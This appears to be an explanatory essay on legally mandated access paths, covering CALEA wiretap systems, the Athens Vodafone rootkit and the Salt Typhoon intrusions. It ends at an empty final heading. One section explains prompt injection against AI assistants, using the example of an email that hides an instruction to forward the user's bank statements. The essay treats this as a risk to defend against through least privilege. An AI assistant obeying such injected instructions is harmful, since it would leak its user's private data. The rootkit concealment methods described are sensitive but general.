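# Legally required access turned against users: wiretap systems, device interfaces and AI assistants

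## What required access is and why it is disputed

The U.S. Congress's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994) requires telephone companies to build their networks so that they can copy a customer's calls to the police when a court orders a wiretap. Companies must have this function ready before any court orders its use, even on lines that will never be wiretapped.

That function is a required access path, a technical way into a system that exists because a law or regulator demands it, or because a maker built it to meet such demands. Such paths also exist outside wiretapping. Device makers provide interfaces for the software that disabled people use, European banks must open customers' accounts to licensed outside firms, and the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) makes the owners of very large platforms share operating-system features with competitors. Under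 the DMA, the EU ordered Google in July 2026 to open parts of Android, its phone operating system, to rival AI assistants.

Intruders have used several of these paths against the people the systems served. Engineers and governments have argued since at least 2000 about whether every required path carries that danger or only badly guarded ones do.

### How a lawful intercept works

Lawful intercept is the function in a communications network that copies a person's calls or data to an authority with legal authorisation. *Security Implications of Applying the Communications Assistance to Law Enforcement Act* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2006) describes how investigators first connected to a subscriber's line on the telephone pole and later to the same line inside the phone company's exchange, where a second line carried the sound to a listening post. These taps caught only what passed along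 the subscriber's line, so they missed calls that the exchange had forwarded to another number. From the late 1980s, the FBI lobbied for a law that would put the tap into the exchange's software.

A modern wiretap starts when an agency, or in some countries a court or other body, sends a warrant to the carrier, according to 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks. itecspec's *5.4 LI interfaces*, a copy of part of those standards, lists what goes with the warrant: an identifier for the target and a statement of whether the agency is to receive the content of the communications, only the records about them, or both. The warrant can arrive electronically or by hand.

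The carrier then enters the order in management software, which can start, change or end a tap. Prevelakis and Spinellis (2007) explained in *IEEE Spectrum* that in exchanges made by the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson, this software is an optional product called the interception management system. The software passes the order to the switch, the computer that connects calls. Separate software in the switch monitors the traffic and, when the target makes a call, copies the conversation into a second data stream. Bellovin and colleagues compare the result to a conference call with a silent, unannounced listener. A delivery function then sends the copy to the agency's monitoring facility.

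When wiretapping is split between management software and the switch, both keep a record of taps. The carrier can then audit itself by comparing the two records to find any tap that nobody ordered, as the security blog BadCyber points out in *The great Greek wiretapping affair*. Vodafone's Greek network, through which unknown intruders tapped phones in 2004–2005, could not run this check because it had the tapping function in its switches but no management system.

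### What CALEA requires

Section 103 of CALEA lists what a carrier's equipment must be capable of:

- isolating one subscriber's communications and letting the government intercept them "to the exclusion of any other communications";
- doing the same for call-identifying information, the dialling and signalling data that show where a communication came from and where it went;
- delivering both in a format that the government can carry to a place away from the carrier's premises;
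- working unobtrusively, while protecting the communications that no order covers and the information about the government's own taps.

Congress also set limits. The law does not let police dictate a specific design or stop a carrier from adopting a new feature. A carrier must decrypt a customer's communications only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. The duty does not cover "information services", such as stored messages and electronic publishing.

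Section 105 contains the main safeguard. A tap within the carrier's "switching premises" may start only on a court order or other lawful authorisation, and only "with the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier", so the police cannot start such a tap themselves. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the law, requires each carrier to make a senior officer or employee responsible for this under its rule *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control* (2021). Carriers must also file a security plan. They may hire an outside firm to carry out the intercepts, but under FCC guidance they remain legally responsible.

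The 1994 law was about telephone companies. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) extended it to companies that run their own broadband networks and to internet telephone services that can exchange calls with ordinary phone numbers. The FCC relied on a clause that lets it treat a service as a carrier if the service replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service and if treating it as one is in the public interest. It reasoned that broadband had replaced the phone line as the way onto the internet. The extension covers only the switching and transmission of data, so it does not cover a provider's storage of email. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in June 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2009).

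The FCC has taken two positions on how well carriers must guard these systems against outsiders. In January 2025, after the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into American carriers, it ruled that Section 105 obliges carriers to secure their whole networks against unlawful interception. It named basic measures such as changing default passwords, requiring a second proof of identity at login and repairing known flaws. It argued that even a well-protected switch is vulnerable if the network around it is poorly protected. Ten months later, under a new administration, the FCC withdrew that ruling. Its *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) confines Section 105 to the switching premises and to the interception of communications in transit, not stored data. The FCC also held that it could not enforce the statute without first adopting rules,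 and that cooperation with carriers had worked better than a uniform mandate.

In July 2026 the GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *Federal Communications Commission* (2026) that the withdrawal was itself a rule, which the FCC had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The FCC had not done so. The decision concerns procedure and does not settle which reading of Section 105 is correct.

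### What an AI assistant needs from an operating system

A phone's operating system keeps apps separate. A chat app normally cannot read what a banking app displays or press its buttons. Much of an AI assistant's appeal is that it can work across apps. A user might ask it to find a flight in an email, add it to the calendar and message a friend the landing time, which involves three apps. To do this, the assistant needs system-level hooks, which are points in the operating system where software can receive information or give commands in ways that ordinary apps cannot.

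The permissions are either context rights or action rights. Context rights let an assistant read the screen, content in other apps or data from the device's sensors. Action rights let it operate other apps or change device settings for the user. An assistant with context rights can expose private material if its maker handles the data carelessly, while one with action rights can send, buy or delete the wrong thing. An assistant with both can read something private in one app and send it out through another.

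That combination matters because of prompt injection, in which an AI system reads text placed in material such as an email and follows it as if its user had written it. A stranger could send a message with an instruction to forward the user's recent bank statements hidden among ordinary sentences. A language model receives both its user's request and the material it is working on as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions have the user's authority. The stranger doesn't need access to the phone if the assistant reads the message and the model obeys it.

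The standard remedy in computer security is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task needs. CALEA applies much the same idea to wiretaps by requiring that a tap isolate one subscriber's communications. The principle is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because nobody knows its task until the user makes a request. If the designer grants broad rights in advance, an attacker who injects an instruction can use all of them. Granting narrow rights one request at a time limits that risk but interrupts the user, who may stop reading the permission questions.

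### Three ways to turn an access path

An intruder can use the required access directly, for example to switch on wiretaps that no court ordered. An intruder can also steal what the access system collects, such as recordings or the list of people under surveillance. The list may be more valuable to a foreign intelligence service than the recordings, since it shows which of the service's agents the police have noticed. Finally, an intruder can take over an account, firm or program that is entitled to use the access, such as a police officer's account, a firm licensed to read bank records or an AI assistant. The intruder's requests then come through the proper channel and look valid. Prompt injection is an attack of this kind, because the attacker uses rights that the user really did give the assistant.

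A safeguard against one kind of misuse may do nothing against another. CALEA's employee rule is meant to prevent unauthorised use of the wiretap function, and it works as long as nobody can command the switch without going through the employee. It offers little protection against a request from a hijacked police account, because the order would look proper to the employee. It also doesn't protect records after a tap has produced them. On the FCC's 2025 reading, Section 105 does not cover stored data at all, although Section 103 still requires carriers to carry out taps in a way that protects information about the taps.

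### The engineers' warnings and the government's case

A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, asked whether the standard it was developing for internet telephone switches should include wiretapping features. Close to 500 people joined a mailing list on the subject, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Few argued strongly for the features, many argued against them, and a sizable part of the room abstained. The IETF (2000) then decided not to consider wiretapping requirements in its standards.

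Some of the IETF's reasons were practical, since national laws differ and an international body is a poor place to write features for each of them. It took no view on whether wiretapping is right or wrong, and it wanted any tapping mechanism that others built to be openly described so that experts could look for flaws. Its security argument was that a system that permits wiretapping must contain a function that someone can use without the sender noticing, so the designer can promise privacy only as long as nobody uses that function. Adding it also makes the system more complex, which raises the risk of accidental flaws. The capability therefore "lowers the security of the system" even when nobody is tapping anyone. The IETF also wrote that experience shows that people sooner or later exploit a vulnerability if one exists, and that human factors are the biggest source of vulnerabilities.

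The argument gives good reason to think that required access weakens security, but it does not show by how much. A legislator can accept every step and still think the loss is small compared with the value of the evidence that wiretaps produce. The IETF had no specific proposal to consider and did not try to weigh the two.

Six years later, Bellovin and eight co-authors made a narrower case, against extending CALEA to internet telephony. The group included Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's founders, and Clinton Brooks, a retired senior executive of the National Security Agency. They largely sided with the government on the old telephone network, where it appeared possible to limit wiretapping to authorised parties because the phone company owned the switch, guarded the building and had its own staff turn on the tap. They knew of the Greek case and treated it as an exception.

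They objected that internet telephony scatters those controls. Suppose Alice calls Bob. Their telephony providers know who they are and help the two devices find each other, but the conversation then runs directly between the devices, through routers that may belong to other companies. The owner of Alice's router could copy the call but does not know it is hers, while her telephony provider knows this but never handles the sound. To tap her, the provider would have to instruct the router's owner to start recording, and the provider might be in a foreign or even hostile country. They doubted that the roughly 1,300 American internet providers with fewer than a hundred employees could secure such a system. They called wiretapping "an architected security breach" and thought that delivering the copy remotely made it easier to abuse undetected. They accepted that a network could technically have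 both intercept facilities and adequate security, as some defence networks do, but thought this politically and socially unlikely for the public internet.

The government argues that criminals could escape surveillance if some services were exempt from required access. In March 2004 the Department of Justice, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to bring internet services under CALEA. In its 2005 order the Commission agreed that criminals and terrorists should not be able to avoid lawful surveillance by moving from dial-up to broadband, and that covering every provider would keep crime from shifting to less regulated ones. It included telephony providers as well as broadband companies because broadband companies might not see details such as call forwarding. The Commission answered the objection that the duty would stifle new services by noting that broadband construction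 had increased in the year after it announced its tentative view.

The order covers security in less detail. When the Commission weighed the public interest, it considered competition, new technology, public safety and national security, but it counted national security only as a reason for access. It did not discuss whether intruders might use the new interfaces. The claim that access can be secured relied instead on the statute's safeguards, above all the requirement that an employee act to enable access. Bellovin and colleagues trusted these controls in a telephone exchange but doubted them elsewhere.

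The disagreement returned in October 2024, when reports linked Salt Typhoon to the carriers' wiretap systems. In Nextgov's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say*, John Ackerly, a former White House technology official, thought most of the existing access served to keep people safe but wanted much clearer security standards for it. The cryptographer Matthew Green objected that police agencies act as if wiretap systems carried no security risk, while hostile states systematically target and breach them.

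## Greece, 2004–2005: wiretaps through Vodafone's own switches

In August 2004, days before the Olympic Games opened in Athens, intruders planted software in the switches of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile phone company. Over the next seven months, the software copied the calls of about 100 customers to prepaid phones. The targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and his wife; the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice; the mayor of Athens; senior naval staff; peace activists; and an employee of the American embassy. Nobody has found any recordings, so it is unclear how many conversations the intruders heard.

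*The Athens Affair*, by the computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis, is the most detailed technical account. It draws mainly on hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee, which they obtained through a freedom of information request. They found that Ericsson's switches already included the part that copies calls, even though Vodafone had not bought the wiretapping option and did not have the software for controlling it. The intruders therefore did not have to build a complete wiretap.

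### A wiretap function without its controls

In early 2003 Vodafone's technicians upgraded the switches to a new release of Ericsson's software. Ericsson said in an accompanying letter that the release included the subsystem that carries out taps. The management system was sold separately. According to The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015), Vodafone had not paid for the management system or the digital key that activates the tapping function, because Greece had no law for wiretaps of this kind. The Intercept dates the delivery to January 2002, a year before the upgrade that Prevelakis and Spinellis describe. Prevelakis and Spinellis list Ericsson's description of the release and its delivery as separate events, which may explain the difference.

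Vodafone's network therefore held working interception code that its staff had no normal way to operate and little reason to think about. Fierce Wireless' *Vodafone, Ericsson clash over Greek wiretap issue* reported that Vodafone and Ericsson later clashed before parliament over that software. The letter at least shows that Ericsson had told Vodafone about the function.

The Greek decree that set out procedures for lawful interception took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered the rogue software removed. Vodafone ordered Ericsson's lawful-intercept package that October and received it in November.

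These dates matter because Greek law had not required Vodafone to install the function, although people often cite Athens as a case of a government-mandated back door turned against the government. The function was most likely there because Ericsson sold similar software to carriers in many countries, including some, like the United States under CALEA, that require carriers to be able to tap calls. It was still a required access path in the broader sense, since Ericsson built it to meet such requirements, but Vodafone was not running it under a legal duty.

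This partly supports the case for required access. If the decree had come earlier, Vodafone would probably have bought the controls earlier too, and someone at the company would have been responsible for them. But a demand for access in one country can also put a dormant function into networks in another, where the police get no benefit from it and the carrier has no staff assigned to guard it. A national legislature is unlikely to consider that risk. The Greek public was exposed to it for at least a year and a half before the intruders arrived.

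### How the rogue software worked

A telephone switch has to run for years without stopping, because a restart would cut off calls, including calls to emergency services. Ericsson therefore designed its switches so that engineers could change the software while it ran. The intruders used this feature to alter 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in a switch. Their additions let them start a wiretap without using the management system.

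The intruders installed the software in three exchanges between 4 and 10 August 2004. By 11 August, two days before the Olympic opening ceremony, they had entered the numbers to be tapped. In late October they added a fourth exchange but did not use it for monitoring. *Vodafone's 'tappers' named* (Smith, 2006) reported the Greek privacy authority's estimate that the software could have tapped around 4,000 subscribers, many more than it did.

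When a tapped phone made or received a call, the switch set up the same kind of connection as in a lawful wiretap, but sent a copy of the call to one of 14 prepaid "shadow" phones instead of a line at an agency. The software also texted the shadow phones the tapped phone's location and other details of the call. The intruders had opened the first shadow accounts in June, two months before they installed anything.

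The switches were a good target for the intruders because calls crossed Vodafone's core network unencrypted. Encryption protected only the radio link between a phone and the nearest base station. Encrypting calls all the way from one phone to the other would have made the intruders' copies unintelligible but, as Prevelakis and Spinellis point out, it would also have made lawful wiretaps very difficult.

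The intruders put much of their work into hiding the taps. They kept the list of tapped numbers in a part of memory that the switch's other software had no record of. They changed the command technicians use to list running programs so that it left out those connected with the taps. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect, but could not confirm, that the intruders also falsified the integrity check technicians normally run before an upgrade. The intruders could use a hidden back door to give the switch further instructions while its activity log and the related alarm were off.

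The program was a rootkit, which is software that alters an operating system and conceals its own presence. Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no earlier rootkit on a special-purpose machine such as a telephone switch. Ericsson's investigators reconstructed the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code, in a language that few programmers know.

That level of skill makes it harder to say how much the built-in wiretap function contributed. People who could rewrite 29 blocks of code on a running switch might also have been able to write their own call-copying function, or adapt the one that handles conference calls. Doing so would have meant adding more code to a machine they could not stop for testing, and a mistake in their code eventually exposed them. The built-in function clearly saved them work, but the public evidence does not show whether the operation would have been impossible without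 it.

### The comparison that nobody made

A carrier with the complete Ericsson system can routinely compare the taps running in the switch with those its staff have requested. This comparison can expose an illegal tap even if nobody knows how the intruder got in.

Vodafone had no authorised taps in the switches' wiretap system, so its technicians did not need a list of court orders to know that any active tap was illegitimate. They needed a reason to look and a switch that reported its taps accurately. The Intercept is therefore only partly convincing when it argues that the missing management system gave the intruders the opening they needed by leaving no record to compare active taps against.

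Even with the management system in place, an auditor who asked the switch for its list of taps would probably not have found the illegal ones on it. The full version of Ericsson's software would have entered each tapped number in an official register inside the exchange, but the rogue program kept its numbers elsewhere. Vodafone Greece's chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, told investigators that the program worked whether or not the lawful interception system was active. The management system would still have helped, because some employees would have had the job of watching the wiretap function.

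The comparison can catch an intruder inside the switch only if the list of active taps comes from data that the intruder cannot edit. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest a separate monitoring computer running its own software. Call records could also have exposed the intruders, because calls to and from the tapped phones coincided with calls to the shadow phones. Phone companies' marketing departments already searched such records for patterns, but they did it to learn about customers. The switches also saved regular copies of their memory, which contained the tapped numbers, but Vodafone and Ericsson had all this evidence for months before anyone examined it.

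The case seems to have changed how some engineers saw the older telephone network. Bellovin and Blaze had co-signed the 2006 paper that treated Athens as an exception to a generally sound system. A year later, each wrote about the new technical findings, and Spinellis summarised their posts in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (2007). Blaze saw the incident as evidence that built-in interception interfaces become inviting targets. Bellovin made the same point in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007) and stressed logging and process, both of which Spinellis and his co-author had found badly lacking at Vodafone.

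### Undelivered text messages

On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software at the fourth exchange, which they had not yet used for monitoring. The update interfered with the forwarding of text messages from another mobile operator, so the messages failed to arrive and the switch produced an automatic failure report. The errors stopped the next day. They looked odd but harmless, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the cause.

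Ericsson's investigators started with the saved copies of the switch's memory. They found two areas filled with phone numbers and then the programs that used them. They ran those programs in a simulated switch and learned what the software did. Older copies showed when the tapping had begun and who had called whom, at what time and for how long, but did not contain the conversations.

Ericsson told Vodafone about the unauthorised software on 4 March. Vodafone's technicians isolated it on 7 March, and Koronias ordered its removal the next day. He later said that "the company had to react immediately". On 10 March he informed the prime minister's office and the minister of public order, and gave them a list of the tapped numbers. He did not go directly to the police or to the Hellenic Authority for Communication Security and Privacy (ADAE). A 2003 law created ADAE as an independent body to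 protect the privacy of communications, according to its *Annual Report 2006*. The government kept the affair secret until February 2006.

Removing the software protected the customers but ended the best chance of catching the intruders. While the taps were running, police could have located the shadow phones by their radio signals and perhaps found the people holding them. The head of the Greek intelligence service told investigators that Vodafone's decision had left the service unable to act. Prevelakis and Spinellis think removing the software almost certainly alerted the intruders.

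Their own chronology leaves some room for doubt, because in it the shadow phones make no calls after 4 March, the day Ericsson reported its discovery and three days before anyone touched the software. The intruders may have heard of the investigation from someone inside one of the companies. The phones may also have stayed on and kept receiving intercepted calls, in which case the lack of outgoing calls is only weak evidence that the intruders had been warned.

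Other evidence disappeared over the following months, mostly through ordinary housekeeping. Prevelakis and Spinellis describe three losses:

| Record | What it might have shown | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the servers that gave access to the switches' management | Who had logged in, and when | An upgrade of two of the three servers in July 2005 wiped the logs, and Vodafone had kept no backups, against its own policy |
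| Visitor books at an exchange | Who was in the building when the January update went wrong | Vodafone destroyed them when its six-month retention period ran out |
| The switches' own transaction logs | Traces of the original installation | The switches kept them for only five days, because billing data used the same storage |

The visitor books could have been especially useful because, according to a state report, the last person to enter the exchange before the text messages failed had a visitor's badge. One of the affected exchanges stood on the grounds of Intracom, a Greek company that wrote much of the software for Ericsson's switches, so outsiders had to pass through Intracom's gate to reach it. The gate records survived but did not cover visits by Intracom's own employees.

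The police share responsibility for these losses. They could have seized the equipment involved but apparently feared disrupting the phone network, so they mostly interviewed staff and accepted the information Vodafone gave them.

### The fines

In December 2006 ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million. The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* reports that ADAE found the company had failed to protect its network adequately from the hackers, who had targeted 106 users. ADAE also accused Vodafone of obstructing its investigation by failing to disclose the surveillance system, according to Pinsent Masons' *Vodafone fined 76m over Greek wiretap scandal*. In October 2007 Greece's telecoms regulator separately fined the company €19.1 million for breaching privacy rules, according to *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping* (Belic, 2007).

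Vodafone called the first penalty "illegal, unfair and totally groundless", as quoted in EDRi's *Wiretapping scandal in Greece ends with record fine*, and said it would go to Greece's highest administrative court. It also complained that the investigation was incomplete because it left out Ericsson, according to Telecoms.com's *Vodafone Greece fined Eur76m over tapping scandal*. ADAE replied that its inquiry would continue and that it had asked Ericsson to testify.

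Vodafone had a point about Ericsson, which designed the function and shipped it without the controls. But Vodafone ran the network and had reason to know what was in it. Neither company alone had both the technical knowledge and the daily oversight needed to notice a problem. Prevelakis and Spinellis thought that treating the carrier as a scapegoat teaches companies to conceal intrusions. They preferred the kind of continuous outside inspection that aviation authorities carry out on aircraft makers and airlines. A large fine gives other carriers a reason to examine their switches, but also a reason to keep quiet about what they find, unless the law punishes concealment more heavily than the original lapse.

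### Who was listening

Suspicion fell partly on insiders. The skill needed to program these switches was rare in most countries, but many current and former Intracom developers in Athens had it. Smith reported that in mid-2006 ADAE accused five senior Vodafone technicians of installing the software and implicated an Ericsson employee. Neos Kosmos, a Greek-Australian newspaper, quotes ADAE's judgement that help from Vodafone insiders was "absolutely necessary" at certain stages. Prevelakis and Spinellis, who read much of the same evidence a year later, agreed that an insider would have made the early stages far easier, but they saw no conclusive evidence of one and thought the intruders could have worked remotely. No court had tested the regulator's accusation against the technicians.

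The other main suspect is American intelligence. A former senior Greek official told The Intercept that close aides of the prime minister were already convinced of its involvement in March 2005. Phone records are part of the evidence. The shadow phones connected through four antennas in central Athens whose coverage area included the American embassy. According to The Intercept, investigators found that someone had moved the SIM card from one shadow phone into a phone registered to the embassy. They traced more than 40 calls between that phone and embassy numbers, including the Marine guard's.

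In February 2015 a Greek anti-corruption investigator issued an arrest warrant for a former embassy employee on espionage charges. Greek Reporter's *Warrant Issued for Former US Embassy Employee on Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2015) identified him as William B. and reported that the warrant was based on an allegation that he bought four phones in the port of Piraeus in June 2004, three of which became shadow phones. The Intercept named him as William Basil, a CIA officer. It also obtained a confidential prosecutor's report from June 2015, in which the phone shop's manager said Basil's wife was known there.

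In October 2016 another prosecutor, Maria-Sofia Vaitsi, proposed that Basil stand trial for spying, as Statewatch's *GREECE* noted. The proposal did not decide whether he was guilty. The phone evidence, if accurate, strongly suggests that someone at the embassy was involved, but it does not identify who wrote the software, placed it in the switches or gave the order.

The Intercept published a fuller account, with weaker evidence. A former senior American intelligence official, speaking anonymously, said that the Greek government had approved surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) to protect the Games from terrorism. The official said the NSA was supposed to remove its equipment afterwards, but instead switched it off, left it in place and then secretly switched it on again, without telling the CIA's station chief in Athens. ADAE's dates fit parts of this account, since the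 intruders removed some of their software on 28 September, after the Paralympics, and planted new software less than a week later.

If the official is right, the taps began as an authorised use of the network, at least as the governments involved saw it, and became an intrusion when one party ignored the agreed end date. A list of permitted taps would not have prevented that unless somebody also checked that expired permissions had stopped working.

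The NSA documents that The Intercept published are more reliable than the anonymous testimony, but they prove less. They show that the agency sent a large team to Athens and that its hackers targeted Greek communications providers before the Games. A 2012 presentation describes efforts to exploit other countries' lawful-intercept systems, which supports the engineers' warning that hostile or even friendly states deliberately seek out these systems. None of this shows that the NSA broke into Vodafone's switches. The NSA and the CIA declined to comment. The list of victims is also inconclusive because it includes an embassy employee, whom American spies might have had little reason to tap, or might have added to mislead investigators.

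Papageorgiou (2020) still described the identity of the perpetrators as unknown, and put the uncertainty down partly to the involvement of intelligence agencies.

### The death of Costas Tsalikidis

On 9 March 2005, the day after Koronias ordered the software removed, Costas Tsalikidis, Vodafone's network planning manager, was found dead in his Athens flat. He was 38 and due to marry. He had formally accepted delivery of Ericsson's software for Vodafone and met Ericsson's representatives every month. He was therefore well placed to discover the intrusion or to assist it, but nobody has established that he did either.

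A prosecutor closed the first inquiry in June 2006. He found no sign of a crime against Tsalikidis, but he considered the death causally linked to the wiretapping. The family submitted new expert reports in 2012, and prosecutors reopened the case and ordered an exhumation. Tests found no poison but did find a broken bone in the neck, which can indicate strangulation. The experts could not tell whether it had broken before or after death. Two of the three coroners concluded that the cause of death remained unclear. The prosecutor closed the file again in 2014 without explaining why these results did not change the original conclusion.

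The family took Greece to the European Court of Human Rights, which held unanimously in *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017) that Greece had breached its duties under the right to life by failing to investigate the death adequately. The judges criticised the prosecutor for leaving obvious contradictions unexplained and for ordering neither a reconstruction nor a new forensic report. They thought the acknowledged link to the wiretapping made a thorough inquiry more important. The court awarded the family €50,000 in damages and €4,000 in costs.

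The judges called the evidence about Tsalikidis's death inconclusive and suicide "only one of the possible explanations". They did not find that anyone had killed him. The family had complained about the first inquiry too late, so the judges did not rule on its quality.

Greek prosecutors opened a third investigation that November, according to The Press Project's *Tsalikidis doubtful suicide has been deemed a murder*. In 2018 a prosecutor filed murder charges against unknown perpetrators, which allowed the authorities to look for a killer. The iNFOnews headline *Greek phone executive's death in wiretap case ruled murder* overstates this step, since no court had ruled on the cause of death.

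## Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems of US carriers

Salt Typhoon is investigators' name for a group of hackers that American officials tie to the Chinese government. By the FBI's count, the group broke into nine American telecommunications companies, and it also broke into carriers in other countries. China denies involvement. Unlike Vodafone Greece, the American carriers were obliged by CALEA to have working wiretap systems and to put employees in charge of them.

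Officials have confirmed that the Salt Typhoon hackers reached wiretap systems, but most of what they have said about how the hackers got in suggests they used other routes. The common claim that the group "came in through CALEA" dates from the first week of press coverage, in October 2024, when very little was public.

### What the government has confirmed

The best evidence is a joint statement of 13 November 2024 from the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps companies defend their networks. The agencies said that hackers affiliated with China had compromised several telecom companies, stolen customers' call records, and compromised the private communications of "a limited number of individuals", mostly people in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some "information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests"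 under court orders.

The agencies' wording about court orders could mean that the hackers copied the orders themselves, which identify the people under surveillance, or the calls and records that carriers had collected to comply with them. The agencies did not mention CALEA or wiretap systems. Courts also order carriers to hand over stored records, so the statement alone does not establish that the hackers accessed an intercept system.

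At a press briefing on 3 December, a senior FBI official, speaking anonymously, said that the hackers had accessed the systems carriers run to comply with CALEA, which were one of several targets, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The official would not say which intelligence surveillance the hackers had reached, but pointed out that CALEA systems also handle orders under Title I of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies wiretap foreign powers and their agents.

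The government called this briefing itself, and it is the clearest official confirmation that the hackers got into wiretap systems, though an anonymous briefing carries less weight than a published statement. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) later reported that the group had breached the intercept systems of "several" American carriers.

The theft of call records probably affected far more people. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reported from the same briefing that the hackers had unprecedented access to records of who Americans were communicating with, and that most of those people were in the Washington area. In February 2026 Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber official, said the group had stolen information from "well over a million Americans", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding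 stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026). By contrast, the hackers accessed the communications of about 150 high-value targets, according to press reports. Carriers keep call records to bill customers and run their networks, so the hackers could have stolen them from a company that had no wiretap system.

### The first press reports

The public learned of the wiretap connection in early October 2024 from a *Wall Street Journal* article, *U.S. Wiretap Systems Targeted in China-Linked Hack* (Krouse, Volz and colleagues, 2024). Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, the article reported that the hackers had "potentially" accessed information from the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. It said that for months or longer they "might have held access" to the equipment carriers use to answer lawful requests for data, and that they also had access to more general internet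 traffic.

Verizon, AT&T and Lumen did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, Malay Mail (2024) reported. A few days later, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) wrote to the three companies. Its letter repeated the *Journal*'s cautious wording and quoted an intelligence official who had told the *Washington Post* that the access would let China learn "exactly who the U.S. government is interested in", and then frustrate the surveillance or feed it false information.

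Security experts had little more information. Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, called it "a weird story" and guessed from the *Journal*'s first sentence that the hackers had attacked an intermediary that handles wiretap requests, not the carriers themselves. The guess was reasonable because the FCC allows carriers to hire outside firms for this work. Officials have since described intruders moving around the carriers' own networks, which makes his explanation less likely.

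The *Journal* later added Charter, Consolidated Communications and Windstream to the list of victims, according to a Reuters summary published by KSL as *Chinese hack of US telecoms compromised more firms than previously known*. The *Journal* also reported that the hackers had exploited unpatched devices from the security company Fortinet and compromised large Cisco routers. It counted T-Mobile among the companies whose networks they had penetrated, although T-Mobile said it had stopped them from breaching its systems. Outsiders have had few documents to help settle such disagreements. Senator Maria Cantwell said in February 2026 that Verizon and AT&T were preventing the release of cyber intelligence documents about the intrusions.

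### How the intruders got in

At the December 2024 briefing, the FBI official said that the hackers had not necessarily entered through the wiretap systems "in all cases". Investigators had found that at two victims the hackers explored other parts of the network before moving to "the CALEA system and surrounding devices".

The claim that Salt Typhoon came in through CALEA is therefore false for those two companies. The official's wording does not settle what happened at the others. An intercept system has at least one outside connection, which delivers copied calls to the police. An attack through that connection is conceivable, but no official has publicly described one.

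In August 2025, security agencies in the United States and twelve other countries published the fullest official account of the group's methods, *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025). It covers a set of hackers that partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon. The agencies found that these hackers were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. They had not seen the hackers use any zero-day, a flaw unknown to the product's maker. The hackers mostly targeted routers, including the large ones at the core of carriers' networks, and then used trusted connections between companies to move from one network into the next.

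The hackers needed far less skill than the Athens intruders had. The agencies noted that they routinely got into equipment whose owners had left obvious passwords in place. Axios reported that a senior CISA official said at the December briefing that none of the group's methods looked new or highly sophisticated.

The 2025 advisory does not mention CALEA or lawful intercept. This is only weak evidence against the idea that wiretap systems were the usual way in, because the agencies were writing for network defenders around the world, including those in hotels and transport, and had good reason not to publish details about surveillance equipment. They also acknowledged that how the hackers got in remained "a critical information gap" and asked victims for more information.

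Investigators may never fully close that gap. Nextgov/FCW reported that many of the breached systems lacked proper logging. If a carrier has no record of the first login, its investigators can show that an intruder was in the wiretap system but may be unable to show where the intruder came from.

### Whether they listened through the wiretap systems

The hackers listened to calls. Officials at the December briefing said that in a limited number of cases the group had targeted particular people to intercept their text messages and phone calls. Nextgov/FCW reported in April 2025 that the hackers had accessed the personal communications of Donald Trump and JD Vance. Officials have not explained which equipment the hackers used to intercept these communications.

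The Salt Typhoon hackers could have copied the output of wiretaps that were already running, but those covered only people whom a court had allowed the police to tap, presumably not the two candidates on a presidential ticket. They could also have used the intercept system to start their own taps, as the Athens intruders did. If they did, CALEA's main safeguard failed, because the law requires a carrier's employee to enable each tap.

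The hackers could also have left the wiretap system alone and copied traffic elsewhere in the network. Many routers have built-in functions that duplicate traffic to help engineers find faults, so someone who controls the right router may not need a lawful intercept system to see what passes through it. The 2025 advisory describes hackers using such functions on routers they had taken over, though in the case the agencies examined most closely, they were probably after administrators' passwords, not conversations.

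In February 2026 Nextgov/FCW wrote that the hackers had targeted the communications of top politicians "by accessing" the lawful intercept systems. If so, they used the legally required access to listen in. But the article stated this as background, without attributing it to an official or a document. The joint statement lists the private communications and the court-order information as separate losses, and does not say that the hackers reached the communications through the intercept systems. Nextgov/FCW's and Axios's reports on the December briefing do not say so either.

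The hackers therefore appear to have broken into wiretap systems and listened to some politicians' calls, but it is unproven that they used the wiretap systems to listen. This matters for the argument about required access because a stolen list of targets mainly harms investigators and the people on the list, while every customer of the carrier is exposed if foreign spies can switch on the taps themselves.

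### Did the mandate cause the harm?

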